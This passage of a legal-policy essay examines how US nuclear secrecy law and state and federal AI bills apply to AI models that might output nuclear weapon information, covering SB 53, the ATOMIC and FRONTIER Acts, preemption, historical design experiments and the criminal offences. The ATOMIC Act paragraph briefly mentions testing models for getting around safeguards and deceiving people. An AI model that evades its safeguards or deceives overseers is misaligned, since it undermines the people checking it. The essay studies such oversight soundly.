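But SB 53 sets no standard for the framework to meet. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the law only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company could apparently comply by writing that it has no nuclear threshold because nobody outside government can measure the danger. OpenAI does something close to this in its SB 53 framework, which discusses nuclear risk but gives it no separate tier. The Legislature's stated aim, in the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), was "to create more transparency", and it left much of the rest to developers' own care.

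The duty to report is narrow too. Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The listed incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and injuries or deaths after somebody steals a model's weights. A test showing that a model can help design a weapon is not an incident in itself. So a company's published risk assessments under SB 53 might reveal a dangerous finding, but the law does not require the company to test whether its model can help with nuclear weapons, or to alert the authorities if a test shows that it can.

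New York's law began as a somewhat tougher bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted the creation or use of a nuclear weapon among its "critical harms" if at least 100 people died or suffered serious injury. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, already considered it similar to SB 53 in October 2025, and the amendments Hochul agreed with the legislature brought the two closer. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier AI safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

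The European code covers more of the help a weapon-maker would want than American secrecy law does. OpenAI uses the same framework to comply with the code. It describes the CBRN risk as one of enabling attacks or accidents through the "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". This includes radiological weapons and help with buying materials, which American secrecy law mostly leaves out. The company also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

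But European officials would have trouble checking the nuclear part. They have no general right to see American Restricted Data, and a developer that sent them its model's most dangerous answers might be disclosing secrets to foreigners. An American company's safest way to comply may be to describe the nuclear-risk tests of its model only in general terms.

#### Public information under SB 53 and under the Act

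SB 53 does not count a risk from information that a model outputs if the information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The risk still counts if the only other source is another foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind another developer's chatbot.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the definition of Restricted Data covers even new private research on atomic weapons. A weapon detail can also remain Restricted Data after someone has posted it online.

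One law can therefore cover a model's output when the other does not. If a model repeats a leaked design from an obscure website, the risk may fall outside SB 53 even though the design is still secret under the Atomic Energy Act. If a model guides an expert through buying equipment, the advice may contain no Restricted Data but could count as expert-level assistance under SB 53.

The hardest case for SB 53 is a model that collects scattered public facts and works out how they fit together. Each fact is available elsewhere, but the combination may not be available "in a substantially similar form". The law's exclusion for publicly available information should not cover a real synthesis of this kind, but developers could easily apply it anyway, because they make the first judgement and may not understand why the combination matters.

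California's choice is still sensible for a rule about AI, which is meant to identify the danger a model adds. A model adds little danger by repeating what is already in a library. A secrecy law is meant to keep information from spreading further, so a developer that applied only California's test could break federal law without noticing.

### Whether the Act overrides state rules

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state rules explicitly. Courts also set aside a state rule if nobody could obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. The third form is field preemption. If Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it seems to have left no room for the states, courts set aside state rules on that subject, even ones that agree with federal law. Congress can prevent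 this with a savings clause, a provision that keeps other laws in force.

Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law could preempt state rules on nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act already controls who may communicate nuclear secrets, SB 1047 dealt with the same kind of information, and they find no savings clause in the Act. The federal government may therefore already have exclusive authority over this risk. The rule that only the US Attorney General may prosecute the secrecy offences supports their argument, because it suggests that Congress did not want fifty states to have their own policies on nuclear secrets.

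Their point about the savings clause is too strong. Under the U.S. Code's *Applicability of other laws* (2018), the Act's secrecy offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". The clause does not mention states, and Congress may have been thinking of other federal statutes, such as the Espionage Act. It also covers only the criminal provisions, not DOE's power to decide what is secret. But a state defending its law would certainly quote it.

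The Supreme Court has also treated only part of nuclear policy as exclusively federal. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), it held that regulating nuclear safety was a federal matter, but it let California halt new nuclear plants for economic reasons. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal control of radiation safety did not bar a state-law award of punitive damages against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker. Neither case concerned secrets, where the federal interest is probably stronger, but both suggest that a court would examine what a state law regulates before striking it down.

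SB 53 should survive that question because it does not tell anyone which nuclear facts to publish or withhold, and a developer can describe its safety procedures without revealing how a weapon works. Nuclear weapons are one item in a definition that also covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. To protect national security or comply with federal law, a developer can redact what it publishes. The Office of Emergency Services can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own.

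A narrower conflict could still arise. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, as CalMatters notes, but state officials read them, and most state officials have no clearance for Restricted Data. If California insisted on seeing a model's exact answers about weapon design, federal law would probably prevail on that point, but the rest of SB 53 could stand.

The argument is stronger against a law like SB 1047, which would have imposed liability for what a model revealed. But that liability depended on mass casualties, and *Silkwood* shows that states can sometimes award damages in a field where they cannot set safety rules. A successful challenge would also remove only the nuclear part of the law and leave the biological and chemical parts in place.

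If Zhang and Henderson are right, however, their argument strengthens the case that existing law is not enough, because the Act would block state rules on nuclear information without replacing them with any duty to test.

The federal government has so far challenged state AI laws by other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on such laws, and that in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That objection does not apply to the nuclear argument,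 which relies on a statute that Congress passed in 1954.

Some defenders of state regulation would leave this subject to the federal government anyway. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

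### Proposals for federal thresholds

Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises questions of nuclear secrecy, and to advise developers on how to test for it. They want this to cover open-weight models, because nobody can take back a secret once people have downloaded the model, and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by doing research with tools. They also want a clear process for smaller developers. The government could publish this process but keep the test questions classified, which would address most of the concern about revealing where the line is.

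In early December 2026 no federal law required nuclear testing of AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers for early access to their models (FedScoop, *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). The reviews it set up are voluntary (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A text the House Science Committee (2026) published later that month would also rely on voluntary agreements, under which a federal centre could run classified or unclassified tests for nuclear and other threats.

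#### Bills that would require testing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to submit them to DOE before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's text would also require them to hand over code, training data and other material on request. A 2026 draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn would similarly require participation in an evaluation programme. Both are general AI safety measures, in which nuclear weapons are at most one concern among several.

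The bill closest to a rule on testing AI models for nuclear risks is the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, introduced in the House on 27 July. It would direct the NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), the national laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high. Developers would have to give the testers secure access. DOE would report to Congress within a year and then annually during the seven-year programme.

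Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, sponsored the bill with Jacobs, a California Democrat. Maloy told Deseret News (2026) that people in different parts of the government already evaluate risks to highly classified information. Her bill would formalize this work and have the laboratories test models before they are released to the public.

This would fill the largest gap in the Atomic Energy Act, because covered developers could no longer choose not to look. It might also let people who know the secrets make the judgement. But the sponsors describe a programme of testing, technical standards and reports, with no fixed level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. Congress would decide later whether to pass further legislation.

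The ATOMIC Act would also leave out small developers, since it applies only to companies that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Starting with the largest companies makes some sense because they usually have the most capable models, but they also already have contacts in government. A small company worried about its model would still have no clear place to take it.

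Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would address the lack of a duty to report. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous discoveries, including nuclear and radiological threats, in models that the Commerce Department had designated as capable enough to be a significant risk, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Unlike SB 53, the bill would cover dangerous capabilities as well as harm that has already happened. It also has protections for classified information, which any useful report on nuclear capability would need.

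#### The FRONTIER Act and the power to stop a model

The broadest of the bills is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It counts help with a nuclear weapon as a catastrophic risk if the help is "not publicly available", and it copies SB 53's exclusion for public information. Large developers would have to write their own risk thresholds and follow them, under minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. Private organisations with federal licences would assess the very largest developers. Like the companies, those organisations could not judge nuclear answers properly without cleared staff.

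The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring ten years in prison. The Atomic Energy Act gives DOE no power this direct, since DOE has to persuade the Attorney General to sue and then a judge to agree.

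But the bill could also weaken the Atomic Energy Act. It would make these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute would authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to the new section, and the Atomic Energy Act does not. If DOE sought an injunction against a model about to reveal a weapon design, the developer could argue that the department had used the wrong law. The government would answer that it was enforcing secrecy, not preventing a catastrophe, but the bill covers any action that rests "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. A sentence exempting the Atomic Energy Act would remove the doubt.

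The bill as introduced would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from the same sponsors, could have displaced three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan proposed a change on 19 November that would let states keep stricter rules. Under that version, a state could presumably require more testing of AI models for nuclear risks than Congress does, unless a court accepted the argument based on the Atomic Energy Act.

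Any of these bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). It finds support in both parties for mandatory rules, but considers their scope and timing uncertain while a Republican president can veto them.

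## The case against relying on secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act and nuclear thresholds for AI models are both meant to keep dangerous information from people who might use it. Some critics doubt that such secrecy does much good. They argue that people with enough training can find the basic knowledge in a library or work it out themselves, and that governments should focus on guarding bomb material, controlling specialised equipment and detecting hidden programmes. The best evidence for their view comes from people who tried to design a nuclear weapon without access to secrets.

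### Designs from public sources

Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth report, an official history of the Manhattan Project that barely mentioned sensitive subjects such as the chemistry of plutonium. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania then held seminars on the bomb, using the report and scientific papers from before the war. None of them was an expert on the topics they presented, which was the point according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, but they still went beyond what the report had disclosed.

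John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, attracted far more attention in 1976 with a paper on bomb design that he wrote from public sources. He hoped to show that if he could do it, almost any intelligent person could, and that "stronger safeguards have to be placed on the manufacturing and use of plutonium" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson). According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Phillips and his supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, went to the press because they thought publicity was needed to get across the point that there were no real secrets.

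It is less clear what the government did with the paper. Zhang and Henderson write that the government classified the work and made it illegal to distribute, and Time magazine also reported that it was classified. Neither account names an official or dates the decision. Time also wrote that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. *National Insecurity*, Strasser's 1980 article for the Harvard Crimson, gives a milder account in which Pakistani diplomats asked Phillips for a copy in 1977 and he told the CIA and other agencies. Quist's list of disputes over privately generated Restricted Data also omits Phillips, although it includes a much less famous dispute about a private company's fusion research.

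The born-secret doctrine may explain the confusion, because the paper could have been Restricted Data without any official decision, and someone in government may have told Phillips so. The claim that the government "classified" the paper is therefore plausible, but these accounts do not show that anyone issued a formal order.

The paper is also little evidence of how easy it is to design a bomb, because nobody built the device and people at Princeton argued for months about whether it would have worked.

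#### The Nth Country Experiment

The government had already run a much better test in secret. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon. The laboratory wanted to know what "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could achieve with unclassified technology, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment's name refers to the worry at the time that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb.

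According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, the physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified help with computing, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but Dobson and Selden did not finish their draft report until December 1966. The experiment ended in the spring of 1967 with a hypothetical test of the design.

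The official conclusion of the Nth Country Experiment was that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy has blacked out most of the detailed findings, but James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the reports, said in his briefings that the success itself was not secret. Dobson recalled Frank telling the team that their device would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

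The physicists needed high-level security clearances even though they worked from public sources, because the Act made their design secret as they produced it. DOE still withholds their bibliography. The list would save a weapon-maker from having to work out which documents are useful, which is much of the work, although to a critic it is absurd to keep a list of public documents secret.

The experiment is strong evidence that outsiders could produce a basic design sixty years ago. It is slightly weaker evidence that the knowledge was legitimately public, because the physicists reported "possible security leak[s]" both at the laboratory and in the open literature. DOE has redacted the details, so readers cannot tell how much the leaks helped. A critic of secrecy could reply that a leaked secret is as available to a weapon-maker as a published fact.

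### What secrecy has achieved

Trying to enforce secrecy can confirm that a guess is right. In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces the American system from its wartime origins and discusses Howard Morland, who wrote the *Progressive* article without a clearance or access to secrets. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of the book in Physics Today, asks whether the secret of the hydrogen bomb was really a secret if Morland could uncover it, and whether the government leaked it by trying to suppress his drawings.

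Withholding research can also reveal information. Quist recounts that a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were publishing in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. American scientists may have kept their results from Germany, but by not publishing they also hinted to the Soviet Union that the work was important.

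Secrecy can also slow the country that practises it. Leo Szilard, who had pressed for physicists to withhold their papers, told the Senate in December 1945 that the rule against sharing information between research groups had delayed the American bomb. He thought the Americans should have realised in the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon. British scientists, who could talk more freely, put the facts together and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard believed that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. He had a grievance against the Army and could not prove this, but Quist reports that an official of the wartime research office also thought the office had probably divided up information too much.

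Despite these problems, the system has proved very hard to change, so its survival is poor evidence that it works. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released a great deal of nuclear information in the 1990s under the Openness Initiative. Wellerstein judges that the initiative's lasting effect was limited, according to a review of his book by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Nobody could take back what she had released, but later secretaries behaved more like those before her.

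### Fewer secrets and better-guarded material

In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that DOE protect narrowly defined, important areas more strictly and keep much less secret elsewhere. If officials protect too much, people with clearances stop taking the rules seriously and the important secrets get less attention.

DOE's own review that year reached a similar view about sensitive unclassified information. According to Quist, the reviewers wanted DOE to limit this category to information about security arrangements for nuclear sites and material, and to classify any scientific information dangerous enough to withhold.

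The same advice would suit an AI developer. A model that refuses every question about nuclear physics frustrates students and reactor engineers, and most of what it withholds is available elsewhere. A safeguard limited to detailed weapon design would do less damage and might be easier to defend, but the developer would still need DOE to tell it which details are important.

Some critics would go further and rely mainly on controlling nuclear material. Congress took a step in this direction when it opened up civilian reactor technology in 1954. As Quist explains, Congress relied on safeguards to stop anyone from diverting the material to weapons, and accepted some risk that other countries would use American reactors to make weapons.

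The figures in the Livermore reports also support this approach. The design took about three person-years of work by junior physicists. Producing material for the weapons required plants that cost about $60 million at 1960s prices and some $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The National Security Archive considers access to this material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

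Zhang and Henderson apply the argument to AI. They wrote in 2025 that the risk of a model producing Restricted Data would grow as models approached the ability of an undergraduate like Phillips, and the best models have since passed that level. They suggest that if the average person can use a model that reconstructs nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on "downstream interventions", measures that apply after somebody has the information. They make this suggestion at the end of an article that mostly calls for clearer federal thresholds, and they do not specify the measures.

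The press lawyer Floyd Abrams put the argument more bluntly in 1980, telling Congress that material once public "cannot effectively, let alone constitutionally, be later rebottled as a secret", according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf has raised related doubts about whether a nuclear classifier protects much.

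### What secrecy can still do

Secrecy can be useful without being perfect, because delaying a weapons programme by a few years gives a government more time to discover it and respond. The Livermore physicists took almost three times as long as the laboratory expected. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. He placed Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They could also use Livermore's computers.

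They did not learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing at Livermore. A small group working alone would have no Livermore expert to ask and might waste years and scarce material on a mistake. Somebody who gets a design from an AI model has the same problem, unless the model is reliable enough to trust.

Openness has also done some damage. Between 1955 and 1978, American officials declassified large amounts of nuclear information, partly to promote civilian nuclear power. Quist reports that some of it did more to help other countries develop nuclear weapons than the officials had expected, and that India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to concern about this. Six major reviews of DOE's information controls between 1988 and the early 2000s essentially agreed that even some unclassified nuclear information needed protection. These reviews are evidence that design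 and production knowledge makes some difference.

The critics' evidence is also mostly about basic weapons. Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A government that already has a simple weapon could learn a lot from the secrets of a more advanced one, and guarding nuclear material would not stop it, because it already has the material.

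Finally, building a weapon from a design takes practical skills that people learn from experience and from colleagues, which scholars call tacit knowledge. Frank told his audiences that most technical people would think it much harder to transfer understanding than to hand over blueprints. This point helps both sides of the debate. It means that a leaked design is less dangerous than it sounds and that secrecy about designs was never the main protection.

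AI weakens some of these defences more than others. A capable model can replace much of the reading and calculation that took the Livermore physicists years, so secrecy should cause less delay. It can also explain practical problems, though it cannot give anyone experience of handling dangerous metals. Guarding material probably still matters most against small groups, but it does nothing against a state that has its own material, so it makes sense to stop models from supplying the information too. A government can guard both secrets and material, as DOE already does.

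### A voluntary secret about cryptography

AI developers have recently kept a serious discovery secret in a field that has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

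The statement cites no legal duty to do any of this, and there does not appear to have been one. The president's order on classification does not cover the companies' own results, just as it does not cover private research in biology, and the Atomic Energy Act does not cover mathematics. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the House committee examined in its 1980 report, a government agency can have the Patent Office keep an invention secret, but only if the inventor applies for a patent. Discovering a mathematical weakness is not obviously an incident that developers must report under California's SB 53. A government contract could have imposed a duty, but the companies mention no such contract.

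The government's behaviour also suggests that it had little legal power to restrict the research. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive communications, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, to leave the work to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. The companies appear to be continuing the research. They argue in their statement that slowing legitimate research "will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Critics of nuclear secrecy hold the same view.

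Only days earlier, Anthropic had published other cryptographic results, which described an attack on lattice-based encryption, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. The attack was far too demanding to carry out in practice. Anthropic shared drafts with the government and outside cryptographers before publishing, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). The company was thus able to publish results it considered harmless while withholding those it considered dangerous.

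Even this brief secrecy caused trouble. Rumours spread that the companies could break most encryption. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted its title in scrambled form, and that someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the secrecy for needless panic. A group of more than twenty cryptographers urged AI companies to share their findings, including which systems had resisted attack.

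The episode is evidence that two rival companies can handle a dangerous discovery responsibly without a criminal statute. But both companies had their own reasons to be careful, because their systems also depend on the cryptography. A smaller company, or one that publishes its model weights, might not do the same, and even these two might not if staying silent meant giving up a product. Outsiders also cannot check what the companies withheld or whether they were right to withhold it.

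Secrecy is easier to justify in cryptography because organisations can switch to newer standards that the withheld findings do not affect. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. American and British authorities want everyone to have upgraded by the start of 2031, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. The companies therefore need to keep their methods secret for only a few years. Nuclear secrets have to last much longer, because no upgrade will make a good bomb design harmless.

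Withholding the methods was not enough, because a model that has found a weakness might find it again for someone else. Both companies are therefore strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A model that could work out a weapon design would need similar safeguards, even if its developer never published the design.

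## Whether the Act covers what an AI model says or stores

If a chatbot works out a nuclear weapon design, the design may well be Restricted Data, but the chatbot's developer has probably not committed a crime under the Atomic Energy Act. The main disclosure offence, section 2274, also requires that somebody communicate the data to another person while intending harm or having reason to believe harm will follow. Congress had in mind people who know what they are disclosing, and a company whose software writes millions of answers a day usually does not know what they contain.

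Courts have had little chance to interpret this offence. Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an analysis of how American law might limit dangerous AI. In 2008 the government arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, who had given an Israeli agent documents that included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher think he plainly broke the Atomic Energy Act, but prosecutors charged him with espionage. Mark and Scher also note that a public trial can expose more secrets. This problem would be acute in a chatbot case, because prosecutors might have to confirm that the chatbot's answer was correct in order to prove that it was Restricted Data.

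### Whether the answer is Restricted Data

The Act applies to information from a machine as it does to any other information. The Department of Energy's classification regulation defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge, as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". How the model arrived at its answer matters more. When a chatbot repeats a declassified fact, the fact stays declassified, while leaked classified information usually stays classified.

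#### Combining public facts

Zhang and Henderson think it very likely that a model's answer can be Restricted Data even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which the government argued that Howard Morland's article was dangerous because it brought together concepts that nobody had disclosed together before.

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) gives less support than has been suggested to the view that public facts can become secret merely because somebody puts them together. Judge Warren found that the article in the case also contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that were not public, so he did not have to decide that question.

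DOE's regulation supports their view better. Under its rule on "association", a trained official may classify a document if two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement. A separate rule on "compilation" covers large collections of similar unclassified items whose selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value to justify classification. Under that rule, DOE could perhaps classify a thorough, well-organised answer even if it contained no new idea.

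But both rules depend on review by somebody with access to DOE's classification guides. The guides list in detail what is secret, and DOE limits even the unclassified ones to people who need them. A developer can know that some combinations of public facts are secret without any way to learn which ones.

#### Deriving something new

A model may also work out something that nobody has published. OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, which suggests that this can already happen in mathematics. Weapon design is a different field, but a developer can no longer rely on excluding secrets from a model's training data to keep them out of its answers.

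The Act has no exception for new discoveries, but a physics result does not become secret just because it is new or because the same physics applies to nuclear weapons. DOE presumes that basic science is open, and it can classify a new result only if releasing it would pose an undue risk.

Read literally, the phrase "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons could include a model's wrong answers, even a design that would never work. But releasing such a design would rarely pose an undue risk. Accuracy was much of the problem in 1979, when Warren found that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American hydrogen bombs.

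#### The missing signature

The best argument that a chatbot's answer is not Restricted Data is that neither the Secretary of Energy nor the Deputy Secretary has classified it. Only these two officials can classify private information, and they cannot realistically review every chatbot conversation about physics.

Their power covers information "privately generated by persons in the United States", which implies that a person generated it. The regulation's definition of a person includes individuals, companies and governments, but not software. DOE would probably treat the developer or the user as the person who generated the answer. If it did not, the rule on private information might not apply, and the developer would then lose the protection of the requirement for the Secretary's signature.

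### How DOE has treated private inventions

The Department of Energy has used its power to classify private work. The best-known example is SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing since 1992. USEC, an American enrichment company, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. The department's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) announced that the Secretary had classified parts of the process as privately generated Restricted Data. The notice is less than a page long and does not identify those parts.

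A Greenpeace report, quoted in Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation*, called SILEX the first privately held technology to receive this classification. Global Laser Enrichment, the company formed to commercialise the process, describes it as the only privately owned technology classified under US law.

Both claims appear to be wrong. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) reported only that the government had not used the Act this way for more than twenty years. The newsletter later called SILEX the "first and only" case, but then published a correction reporting that DOE's director of classification knew of at least one other, which involved a similar laser method. A former director recalled that some laser fusion technology developed by a private company, KMS Fusion, was considered classified in the early 1970s. SILEX was the first case only under DOE's 1998 rule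 on private information.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission also published a notice to private inventors, instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to tell it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. A similar approach might suit AI. DOE could ask developers to contact it once a model had shown a specified ability, which would in effect be a nuclear threshold. DOE would still depend on developers to run the tests that reveal the ability.

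An inventor can easily come up with an idea without knowing that the government already treats it as secret. In 1961 one of the Commission's laboratories began classified research on laser enrichment. Two years later a company called Radioptics proposed the same idea to the Commission, according to a history published by Optica, the optics society. The company later sued the Commission for violating its trade secrets and lost. An AI developer is in much the same position, except that its model may contain such an idea without anyone at the company noticing.

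The SILEX case is a weak guide to what would happen if an AI developer objected. A DOE official called the process "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision. They needed the government's cooperation to build an enrichment business, and secrecy may have protected them from competitors. An AI company would have much more reason to go to court if the government told it that its main product contained nuclear secrets.

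Secrecy News distinguishes new inventions such as SILEX from disputes such as Morland's, which concerned information the government had already produced and classified. This distinction weakens the argument about the missing signature. If a chatbot reconstructs a design that DOE classified decades ago, DOE can say it made its decision then. The argument is much stronger for a model that invents a new way to enrich uranium, because nobody has decided anything about that method.

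### Who communicates the answer

The U.S. Code makes it an offence to communicate the data to somebody, but when a chatbot produces the data, it is not obvious who has communicated them.

The model cannot commit the offence, because the law does not treat software as a person. Mark and Scher, writing about freedom of speech, expect courts to treat a chatbot's output as the amplified speech of the human who uses it. If courts applied the same idea to this offence, the user would be both speaker and audience, so nobody would have communicated anything until the user passed the answer on.

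The idea that a chatbot's output is the user's speech fits some conversations better than others. A user who asks a chatbot to polish a letter is clearly the letter's author, but one who asks a vague question and receives a weapon design has not said anything about weapon design. Mark and Scher accept that users may have less control over the output as models become more capable, though they doubt that this would persuade a court that the speech was not the user's.

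A developer that runs the model on its own computers is a more natural candidate for the one who "communicates" the answer, because its computers write and send it. Warren held that "communicates" includes publishing in a magazine, so the offence doesn't depend on a private conversation between two people. The developer differs from a telephone company in that its product composes the message rather than carrying someone else's, though it might argue that both transmit secrets without knowing it.

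The developer has a better defence in the first part of the offence, which requires "possession of, access to, control over" the data. If the model derived the design during a conversation, the developer had nothing to possess before then. Afterwards, the developer had a copy on its servers, but perhaps no employee knew. A prosecutor could reply that a company controls whatever its computers hold, but courts are usually reluctant to find that someone possessed something unknowingly.

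Information also flows from users to developers. An engineer who pastes Restricted Data into a hosted chatbot transmits it to the company that runs the chatbot, and the Act counts a company as a person. This is the simplest way for a chatbot to become involved in a breach, and it doesn't depend on the model's abilities.

### What the developer had reason to believe

Hardly any developer intends to injure the United States, so the case would depend on the lesser offence in section 2274(b) and on what the developer had reason to believe.

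Zhang and Henderson think a developer's state of mind may be easier to prove than it sounds. They point to developers' own public warnings about CBRN risks. They also argue that once Warren had found the information dangerous, he more or less assumed the magazine's state of mind. Under that approach, if the government proved that a model was revealing dangerous combinations of facts, it would have little left to prove about the developer.

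This is a fair reading of the opinion, which says very little about why the editors had reason to believe the article would do harm. But Warren's findings of fact show that the editors had received an official warning about a particular text, which most AI cases would lack. On 1 March 1979 DOE's general counsel telephoned them and said that the article contained Restricted Data, and that publishing it would injure the United States and help other nations. The next day an assistant secretary told them much the same in person and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The editors disagreed with the government about the danger, and on 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order.

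A statement that AI models are getting closer to real CBRN risks is much vaguer. It does not identify any data, while section 2274(b) concerns what will happen to "such data". It also describes only what could happen, but the offence requires reason to believe that somebody *will* use the data for harm. A developer that published a warning and then built safeguards can say that it expected the safeguards to work.

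A criminal conviction would also require proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas Warren was deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, for which the government needed to show only a reasonable likelihood of winning. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court held that very similar words in the Espionage Act required the defendant to have acted in bad faith. If the same is true of section 2274(b), a developer that honestly misjudged its model would not be guilty under that section. A prosecutor could answer that the Atomic Energy Act puts intent and reason to believe in separate offences with different penalties, so reason to believe should require something less than bad faith.

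On balance, Zhang and Henderson's argument is more convincing for an injunction than for a prosecution. A developer's general warnings might help persuade a judge to stop a release, but they are unlikely to be enough for a conviction.

A developer could no longer claim ignorance if it left its model unchanged after DOE wrote to it about a particular answer. The same would be true if people who know the secrets tested the model and found that it was revealing them. The offence therefore works best after the government has found the problem and told the company, as it did with *The Progressive*.

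#### Developers with federal contracts

Another offence may apply to a developer that sells its models to the federal government. Section 2277, in the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, applies to any present or former contractor of any US agency. It covers "any Restricted Data", and the text does not require that the contractor learned the data through its government work. As with other insiders, the offence requires that the contractor at least have reason to believe the data are Restricted.

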